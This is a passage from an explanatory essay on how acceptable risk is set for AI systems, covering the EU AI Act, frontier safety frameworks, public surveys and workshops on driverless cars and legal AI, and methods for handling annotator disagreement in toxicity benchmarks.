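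Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's wording, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and developers would involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant". The final article requires only that the risk be "judged to be acceptable" and does not mention stakeholders. The current text, with amendments up to July 2026, requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The article covers only risks that developers can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. Developers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but they do not have to consult these groups.

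These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about jobs, education and public benefits. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the standards that should explain how to comply were late. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

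The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must apply acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, but they set the level of acceptable risk themselves. The same paper finds that developers usually judge the acceptability of each risk separately and rarely explain how they would judge all the risks together. Following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

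In the United States, the NIST framework is voluntary and does not set a tolerable level of risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. This makes a company's own standard legally enforceable, which is useful only if the standard is specific enough for others to tell when the company has violated it.

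### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission called lack of trust a main obstacle to the use of AI in Europe and promised an "ecosystem of trust". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act then equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the draft they examined, a high-risk system would achieve its "high level of trustworthiness" by passing a conformity assessment before sale. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises their objection that developers end up deciding whether their own systems are trustworthy, when the public should take part.

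Trust and low risk do not always go together. A claimant may have good reason to distrust a benefits office that never explains its decisions or corrects its mistakes, however accurate its software is. People may also trust a friendly chatbot whose advice is dangerous. The criticism concerned the draft, but it largely still applies, since the final article does not require anyone except the developer to judge the risk. The criticism can be taken too far, though. A system with a high risk of serious harm can hardly be trustworthy, and the Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight give people reasons for trust that a risk figure cannot.

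### The limits AI developers set for themselves

Regulators leave the level of acceptable risk to developers, so the developers' own safety frameworks matter a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores.

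The scores are based on written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little would score poorly, while detailed promises would earn a company a high score even if it broke them. SaferAI staff also helped write the third-placed framework, from the company G42.

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, was one of the weakest areas. Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from attacks that used weapons of mass destruction or targeted critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But no company combined severity with probability, as the HSE's limits do. A framework that gives only severity is compatible with very different levels of risk. An event that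 kills 5,000 people causes an average of five deaths a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and 500 if the probability is 1 in 10.

Safeguards against misuse had the same problem. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for them, such as an attack success rate below 1%. Without such a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has failed the company's test or the company has relaxed it. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

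OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic suggested in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the risk. This approach compares a developer's risk with that of the present system, which can itself get worse. If several companies reasoned this way, each could truthfully say that it had added little risk while the total kept rising.

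Companies have continued to revise their frameworks. The assessment of Anthropic covers a version from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the scores may no longer describe the company's commitments.

In the versions they assessed, Stelling and colleagues found no documented process for setting a risk tolerance. Scores for seeking public input or outside guidance on it were almost all 0%. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. None of the companies had committed to asking the people who would bear the risk how much of it they would accept, although researchers have begun to ask the public this in surveys.

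## Asking affected people what they accept

The hospital could ask its patients about the ranking tool in several ways, and would get different kinds of answers. A questionnaire might show that 70% of patients are comfortable with software that ranks them. An hour's conversation with a few patients who need an interpreter might reveal that nobody tells them when their place in the queue changes. To choose a method and interpret the answers, the hospital first needs to know what shapes people's judgements of risk.

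### What risk judgements respond to

Whether people accept a risk depends on more than its expected harm. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities and technologies that people already accepted with the benefits they provided. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

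Starr's approach, called revealed preference, assumes that society has already struck a good balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. As Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than existing ones with similar benefits. Driverless cars would only have to be as safe as human drivers. But people may put up with a familiar risk only because they have no alternative.

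In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. In a later review, *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped the characteristics that affect such judgements under two headings. "Dread" covers lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe, or poorly understood by the people exposed to them.

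The hospital's tool has many of these characteristics. Patients do not choose it and cannot see it working, and some face three times their previous risk under the new version. They may therefore object to it more strongly than to a nurse who makes as many mistakes.

### Four ways of asking

| Method | What it yields | Cost | Whom it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | How common a view is, and whether it is changing | A few minutes per person | People who lack time, internet access or the survey's language | The question is simple and people already have a view |
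| Scenario or choice experiment | How answers change when one feature of the system changes | Careful design and usually several hundred people | The same people, and those who find small probabilities confusing | Evaluators need evidence for a threshold or a trade-off |
| Interviews and workshops | People's reasons, and harms that experts overlooked | Hours of skilled staff time | People who cannot travel or dislike speaking in groups | Evaluators do not yet know what to ask |
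| Citizens' panel | Judgements that people reach after hearing evidence and arguing | Several days of paid time, with experts and independent facilitators | People with jobs or caring duties, unless organisers pay for cover | Values conflict and the decision is hard to reverse |

An evaluator with enough money would combine interviews, surveys and panels. A hospital, for example, could interview patients to learn which harms matter to them, then survey a larger number to find out how common those concerns are. It would need a panel only if the survey showed a real conflict between groups.

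### Opinion surveys

Surveys are good at showing trends. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that US drivers had become more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. If the results had covered only robotaxis, they might have looked like a general turn against automation.

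Comfort is a poor substitute for a judgement about risk. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, but that they tended to believe such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. A person may expect few crashes and still dislike the idea of a car that nobody is accountable for, so a regulator should not read the 73% as an estimate of danger.

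Most respondents also have little experience of what they are judging. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, who were generally sceptical about the safety of driverless taxis. Only 5% had recently used one. That is about 64 people, so any percentage for users alone could be off by about 12 points either way. The other 95% are still affected because they share the streets with these cars, but their answers cannot show what riding in one is like.

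### How much safer driverless cars would have to be

A scenario experiment describes a system and varies one feature, such as who is driving, between randomly chosen groups. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used this design to measure acceptable risk without asking anyone to name a number. They surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent later surveyed 549 in South Korea. The method has four steps:

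1. Tell half the respondents that the vehicles have human drivers and the other half that they drive themselves.
2. Show everyone a series of risks, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, and ask how acceptable each is.
3. For each group, plot the share of people who find a risk easy to accept, or accept it fully, against the logarithm of the risk.
4. Fit a line to each group's answers and compare the risks that the same share of people would accept.

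If f is the frequency of deaths, the share A who accept the risk is roughly:

A = a − b × log₁₀(f)

Here b is the fall in acceptance for each tenfold rise in risk. Half of the South Korean respondents accepted one death per 100,000 people a year from human drivers, but only about one per 455,000 from self-driving cars, so self-driving cars would have to be about 4.5 times as safe for that half. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, this ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China for deaths, and 4.0 and 2.4 for injuries.

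Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. If Americans gave the same answers as the Koreans and Chinese, the cars would already be safe enough on injuries, but the record on deaths is still too short to judge by.

The absolute figures are harder to believe. South Korea's actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half of its respondents would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel.

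The ratio is more reliable because a general tendency to demand too much affects both groups. But it still depends on how well people distinguish between small risks. If the two lines are parallel and d percentage points apart, and acceptance falls by b points for each tenfold rise in risk, the ratio is 10^(d/b). For example, a 13-point gap and a 20-point fall would give a ratio of about 4.5. If respondents distinguished better between small risks, and acceptance fell by 30 points instead, the same gap would give a ratio of only 2.7.

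A direct check gave some support to the higher figure. Liu and colleagues told 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61, almost the same as the 4.62 another group gave an ordinary taxi. They still feared it more than the other group feared the ordinary taxi (5.36 against 3.51). In experiments that described the two kinds of vehicle as equally safe, lower trust, but not fear, accounted for people's lower acceptance of the self-driving vehicle's risk.

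In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a national sample in the United States what it would take for them to ride in a self-driving car. Only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

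In an experiment with 1,925 online participants, the researchers tested whether overconfidence explains the demand. They told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered their average self-rating from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. It also lowered the standard they set for a human taxi driver, but had no detectable effect on the standard they set for a self-driving car. Overall, participants wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%.

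British results support the same conclusion. In a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people, described by Suraci in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% said they would use an automated car as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer.

In these studies, most people wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but the results do not give a single threshold. A car that is safer than 79% of drivers does not necessarily have 79% fewer crashes, and "much safer" does not specify an amount. Shariff and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents had confused a percentage of accidents with a ranking among drivers.

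Most of the questions also asked about riding in the car rather than allowing it on the road, where it affects pedestrians who never chose to ride in it. Suraci reports that in a separate British survey, support for the widespread introduction of driverless cars was nearly twice as high if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if they would make no difference. People may therefore permit a car that they would not choose to ride in.

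Waiting for a stricter standard can also lead to more deaths, which Shariff and colleagues did not tell their respondents. They cite a RAND analysis that estimated that selling self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. Anyone who uses a survey to set an acceptance criterion should tell respondents what harm waiting could cause and ask whether they still want to wait.

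### Risk acceptance for legal AI

In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) gave a scenario about a tenant and a landlord to 488 German respondents, recruited with quotas for age, gender and education. Both sides ask an AI for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks, and explained their ratings in answers to open questions.

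The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly favouring the benefits. The similarity is surprising because the EU's AI Act treats the mediation as high-risk but not the advice. Either the public does not share the law's distinction, or a quarrel over rent was too minor for the distinction to matter to respondents. One respondent accepted AI settlements specifically for "simple cases" like this one.

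People who believed that AI makes fair recommendations were more likely to accept both uses. Trust in German courts, self-reported knowledge of AI and how often people used it made no significant difference. All the predictors together explained only about 11% of the variation in the answers, so a court would have to ask people what they accept because it could not have predicted this from their age, politics and education.

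The written answers are more useful to a developer than the averages. Respondents mentioned errors most often for both uses, but for mediation the next most common worry was the missing human element, including empathy. A more accurate model would not remove that worry. Some respondents would accept the AI if a lawyer checked its work, and others wanted no machine in court. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that for now AI should be available alongside existing legal services rather than replace them. The disagreement among respondents supports this conclusion better than the averages do.

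The method can also measure trade-offs more directly. The hospital could show patients two arrangements, one with fewer delays overall and one that divides the delays more evenly, and vary the numbers. Suppose most patients preferred the even division when it caused one extra delay a year, but not when it caused five. Managers would then know roughly how much total safety the patients would give up for equality. They would have to report separately the answers of patients who need an interpreter, because the other 90% would otherwise decide the result.

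### Interviews and workshops

Interviews are useful when evaluators do not yet know what to ask. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan et al., 2022) draws on 26 interviews with patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-based infusion pump in intensive care. Participants discussed the technology, how staff would work with it, and what should happen after an incident. The researchers concluded that the effect of AI on the relationship between patients and clinicians deserves more attention. A test of the pump's dosing would not have raised that subject, but 26 interviews cannot show how many patients care about it.

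Workshops let people hear evidence and respond to each other. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, separating drivers from non-drivers. They wanted to know what people thought of the British legal requirement that driverless cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Participants questioned an expert, sorted scenarios, and ranked the kinds of evidence they would trust.

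They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, and seldom mentioned crash statistics. They trusted independent certification and real-world safety data most, and distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. A safety case that relies on the developer's own test results may therefore not persuade the public, however good those results are.

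Separating the groups also revealed that most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, while no non-driver in Leicester did. Studies of driverless cars can easily miss this difference. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky people find the machines and rarely how risky they find the human drivers around them. It also cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

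After seeing the figures for people killed or seriously injured on the roads, participants agreed on the number but still disagreed about how much harm is too much. Those who already trusted drivers found the number proportionate to the amount of driving, while the others found it high.

The workshops missed some people too. Only 11 rural non-drivers attended, partly because the venue in Norwich was hard for them to reach. People who cannot easily get to a city without a car may have more to gain from driverless cars than anyone else in the study.

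### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel goes further, because its members spend several days hearing evidence and discussing it before they reach a conclusion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, that each met for five days. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors favoured accuracy over explanations. For uses outside health care, such as recruitment, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. An ordinary survey would probably have found that people want both, which is little help to a developer who has to give up some of one for the other.

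Small panels can easily leave out the people with the most at stake. If the hospital drew 18 patients at random, there would be a 15% chance that none of them needed an interpreter (0.9^18). The hospital should reserve places for these patients and provide interpreters. Panel members also stop being typical as they learn. Their conclusions are evidence of what people might think after hearing the arguments, so managers should not present them as current public opinion.

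### What public input has changed

Chatbot developers have also begun asking the public which rules their models should follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. This public constitution shared about half its content with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

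They then trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias across nine categories, including age and disability, and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the exercise changed the product that people use much less than it changed the research model.

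OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, these people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules. The participants were not yet representative of the wider public, but their views had already led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some rules where they did not.

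Broad agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many rules for a chatbot, such as not helping a murderer, are uncontroversial. The disputed cases matter more, as does whether the people who disagree belong to the same group. OpenAI also ran the survey and decided which disagreements to act on. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. That would require OpenAI to make some commitment about what happens when the public objects to a rule it wants to keep.

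The British rules for driverless cars show more clearly what participants could and could not change. In June 2026, the government published its draft safety principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Like the workshop participants and many respondents to an earlier call for evidence, it based the principles on behaviours. They cover five broad themes, including hazard perception and interaction with other road users.

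The government did not raise the required safety standard, although many participants had expected driverless cars to do better than human drivers. The law allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the government proposed "equivalent". It argued that such drivers are already better than average, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter rule would delay the benefits. These reasons have substance, and people can challenge them because the government published them.

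When a consultation has no power over the decision, organisers announce the decision first, or publish a summary of concerns without replying to them, and the plan does not change. They can avoid this by stating at the start what is open to change and who will decide. Afterwards, they should publish each main request with their response. If nothing is open to change, they should call the exercise an information session.

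### How answers can mislead

Wording can change the result. In the British workshops, support for the "careful and competent" standard grew after a graph presented it as a "golden standard" well above the average driver. The Department for Transport report recommends defining it as the standard of the very best drivers, but the consultation says only that it is higher than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one the government proposed. Kieslich and colleagues may have inflated approval of the AI by asking people whether they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Researchers can detect such effects by giving random halves of the sample opposite wordings. If the answers differ greatly, researchers should report both results instead of relying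 on one.

Many people also answer without knowing the relevant facts. In the British survey that Suraci describes, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711. Researchers can include factual questions to find out how much respondents know, then supply the missing facts, ask again, and publish the answers from before and after. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries, warns that using driver assistance is not the same as experiencing a car that takes over the driving, and that people's views may change substantially once they have experienced one.

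Samples can leave out the people who bear the risk. If the hospital surveyed 500 patients at random, about 50 would need an interpreter. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for all patients but 14 for this group. If the questionnaire was only in English, the hospital might hear from none of them. Inviting 200 of these patients, in their own languages, would cut the group's margin of error to about 7 points. Surveys can also lose people after they begin. Of the 858 people who began the German survey, 259 did not finish it and another 93 failed a check on whether they had read the story. Excluding them made the answers more reliable, but people who struggle with a long text may be those who most need help with a legal dispute.

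Some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with language models that play people of a given age, sex and political outlook. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers in these roles with those of real Americans. The averages were often close, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. Small changes to the prompt also altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Newer models may do better, but researchers can only find out by asking real people from the same group, and small groups with little existing data are the hardest to check. Simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing questions before a survey begins. Their answers should not count as evidence of acceptance, because even a perfect prediction of a patient's objection would not give her a say.

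### Whether lay people misjudge risk

Experts sometimes argue that the public should not set safety standards because it misjudges risks, and the evidence partly supports them. Drivers overrate their own driving, Britons underestimate road casualties by more than half, and few people intuitively grasp the difference between a risk of one in 100,000 and one in a million.

People may rate a risk as high for reasons other than the number of deaths they expect in an average year. In research by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in the 1970s, students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, although they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the others. They were thinking of how many people it might kill in a disaster, so correcting their estimate of annual deaths would not have addressed their concern.

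Evaluators can separate mistakes from values by giving people the facts and seeing whether their answers change. If a patient rejects the ranking tool because she believes it decides who gets treated at all, she may withdraw the objection once a nurse corrects her. If she understands the tool and still thinks it unfair that people like her face twice the risk of other patients, more statistics will not resolve her objection. The demand for very safe driverless cars may partly reflect values, since it persisted after people's overconfidence was corrected. Shariff and colleagues attribute part of this demand to a bias against algorithms, but people may also have good reason to doubt a manufacturer's safety figures.

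Asking affected people can therefore settle only some questions. Patients are the best authority on how a delay affects their lives and which explanations they understand. They can give strong evidence about which trade-offs seem fair to them and under what conditions they would accept a risk. They cannot determine how often the software makes mistakes or whether an attacker could manipulate it. A majority of them also cannot waive a minority's objection, for the reasons Hansson and Scanlon give.

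The hospital's most useful questions are about the arrangement that uses each version of the tool where it works better. Patients who need an interpreter would still face twice the risk that other patients do, and the hospital could ask them what would make that acceptable. They might ask for a nurse to check every low ranking within 15 minutes, or for someone to tell them in their own language when they move down the queue. Engineers and managers could test whether the hospital meets either condition.

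## Turning people's judgements into tests

Patients who need an interpreter might accept the hospital's ranking tool if someone told them, in their own language, when they moved down the queue. The hospital could start doing this and later stop without noticing, because the supplier updated the software or the night shift ran short of interpreters. A repeatable test would show that it had stopped. To write one, the hospital has to turn a request that everyone roughly understands into a rule that two strangers would apply the same way.

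### From a concern to a test

The hospital could do this in six steps:

1. Record the concern in the patients' own words. They wait for hours without knowing that others have gone ahead of them.
2. Define it. A patient has been told if, within ten minutes of moving down, she gets a message in the language she chose that gives her new waiting time and explains how to ask a nurse to look again.
3. Choose the test items. Staff replay 300 past queue changes, 30 in each of the ten commonest languages, and include night shifts and patients who cannot read.
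4. Set a scoring rule. A case passes only if the message was on time, complete and clear to a native speaker. A missing message is a failure.
5. Fix a threshold before testing, such as 95% of all cases and 27 of the 30 in each language.
6. Go back to the patients. Show them new cases that passed and failed, and ask whether they would have sorted them the same way.

Each step involves a choice that could defeat the purpose. If the definition counted a poster on the wall as telling someone, the test would be too easy to pass to be useful. Meeting the threshold is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 27 passes out of 30 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%. In the last step, patients might reply that they now receive the message but still suspect they are getting worse care, which would mean the definition missed part of their concern.

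In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar sequence from the social sciences, in which researchers define a concept precisely before building anything to measure it. Patients can then argue about the definition without understanding the software. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tried this with "erasure", which covers outputs that deny a group exists, play down its suffering or dismiss its needs. In six workshops, 23 participants wrote their own examples and sorted other examples into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. Their views largely matched an existing expert definition, but they found unclear boundaries and missing cases. They could suggest changes to the definition but had no authority over it.

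### Why a single correct label hides disagreement

Scoring becomes harder when annotators, the people who label the items, disagree. Developers usually ask several annotators to label each item and treat the majority's answer as the "ground truth". This works well for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. But if six annotators out of ten call a comment toxic, it gets the same label as a comment that all ten call toxic. A classifier that matches both labels gets a perfect score, although four of the ten annotators think it got the first comment wrong.

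The disagreement is often between groups. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. If such people are a small part of the annotator pool, the others can outvote them on every comment. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the majority's answer more certain without changing it.

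Annotators may also disagree more than their labels show. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and criticised treating disagreement as noise. They report that workers who check machine-suggested labels tend to confirm them, and that some workers give the answer they think the client wants because disagreeing could cost them money.

Other developers may then adopt the resulting classifier as a standard. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of language models that relies on an automated scorer called the Perspective API. Kumar and colleagues had criticised that scorer for applying one standard to everybody. A developer who runs the test sees only a toxicity score, which doesn't show that people disagreed about what is toxic.

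### Correcting scores for disagreement

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, devised a way to estimate how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They could not simply count the annotators' answers, because some disagreement is carelessness, and people sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same comment twice. For a yes-or-no question, the method works as follows:

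1. Find r, the share of repeated questions to which the same person gives two different answers.
2. Work out p, the probability that a single answer differs from the one that person would usually give. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
3. Correct the split of answers. If a share s of annotators said "toxic", the corrected share is (s − p)/(1 − 2p).
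4. Draw at least ten new labels per comment from the corrected split, and score the classifier against every one of them.

Six out of ten annotators called the comment toxic. On comments with about this much disagreement, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.176. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Removing the slips makes the majority a little larger, but about 35% of people still hold the opposite view. The classifier has to give one answer, so these people will consider even its best answer wrong.

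Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments collected by Google's Jigsaw unit. Their measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best published score on this task was 0.95. After the correction, a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored 0.73.

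One real model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. People often quote the drop as 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures belong to different classifiers. The 0.73 is the highest score a classifier could get by predicting the majority's judgement, and the real model is almost there, so engineers could gain very little by making it better at predicting the majority.

Even at this ceiling, the imaginary classifier caught only 49% of individual judgements that a comment was toxic, because the rest were about comments that most annotators considered harmless. A more accurate model of the same kind would not protect the people hurt by those comments.

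Scores changed much less on tasks with less room for opinion. A perfect score fell to 99.7% for choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word and to 91.1% for recognising objects in small photographs. It fell to 62.6% for judging whether climate articles were credible.

The exact size of the correction is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated p by a method that needs no repeated questions, the ceiling for toxicity rose from 0.73 to 0.81. They also checked the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled three times or more, where each person's usual answer was clearer, and found that it moved the score about a third of the way towards the ideal score. The method also does not weigh how much an error matters to people, and it cannot make up for annotators who differ from the people the system affects.

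Later researchers have tried to account for who disagrees as well as how many. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts each annotator's rating, identifies the group a text targets, and estimates how members of that group would rate it. It predicted individual ratings 22% better than their baseline. Gordon and colleagues developed "jury learning", in which whoever runs a classifier chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts its members' verdicts. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that content moderators chose juries more diverse than the full set of annotators, and that this changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

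Like simulated survey respondents, both methods predict people's answers instead of collecting them. The predictions are likely to be least reliable for groups with few annotators, which are the groups these methods are meant to help.

### Three ways to combine people's answers

Once a developer has separate answers from each group, it still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the pharmacy shows its chatbot's replies to a sample of customers. Fluent English readers make up 70% of customers, and 80% of them accept the replies. Only 40% of the remaining customers do. The average is:

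0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

| Rule | Acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 65% | 68% | Passes |
| At least 50% in every group | 80% and 40% | Fails |
| Jury of 12 with six seats for each group, at least 65% | 60% | Fails |

An average counts every customer equally, and one group's approval can make up for another's refusal. If 93% of fluent readers accepted the replies, the chatbot would pass even if no other customers did. Hansson criticised this total-benefit reasoning in cases where one group carries the risk and everyone shares the gain.

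A floor for each group rules out that trade, as Koopman and Widen's constraints do for road deaths, but it also lets a minority block replies that most customers like. Someone also has to decide which groups get a floor. The pharmacy could divide its customers by language, age or illness, and under a different division another group might fall below 50%, or this one might not show up at all.

The more groups the pharmacy surveys, the more likely it is that at least one will fall below 50% by chance. Suppose the true acceptance rate is 55% in each of ten groups, and the pharmacy asks 50 people from each. Any one group has about a one in five chance of falling below 50% in the sample, and the chance that at least one does is about 90%. The pharmacy could fail the chatbot only when the evidence against it is strong, which leaves the risk of a mistake with the customers, or pass it only when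 the evidence for it is strong, which leaves that risk with the pharmacy.

Under a jury-style rule, the ethical choice is how to divide the seats between groups. If the smaller group had four of the twelve seats, expected acceptance would be 66.7% and the chatbot would pass, but with five seats it would be 63.3% and the chatbot would fail. Giving a group more seats than its share of the population can be justified, especially if its members would suffer most from a misunderstood dose. But a developer could try different juries until one approved the chatbot. Someone independent should therefore set the seats and publish the reasons before the answers are collected.

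The floor seems the best protection here, because a customer who misunderstands a dose gains nothing from other people's satisfaction. But none of the three rules explains why 60% of the smaller group rejected the replies. If the replies were full of idioms, the pharmacy could rewrite them, but better wording would not help if customers did not want a machine to advise them about medicines at all.

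### Tests written with communities

In 2026, several research teams tried to build tests from the judgements of particular communities. Most of this work concerns images, where the usual harm is a demeaning or false portrayal of a group, but the same difficulties would arise in testing the pharmacy's replies.

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants discussed real and AI-generated images of objects that mattered to them, and the researchers turned their comments into rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria.

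One complaint was that guide canes often looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use. The rubric for a guide cane has seven criteria. For example, the cane must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and it must not be wooden or have a crooked handle. An image passes only if it meets all seven. The researchers generated 50 images of each object with five models. One researcher applied the rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it automatically.

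| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement between them | Agreement if GPT-4o had rejected every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
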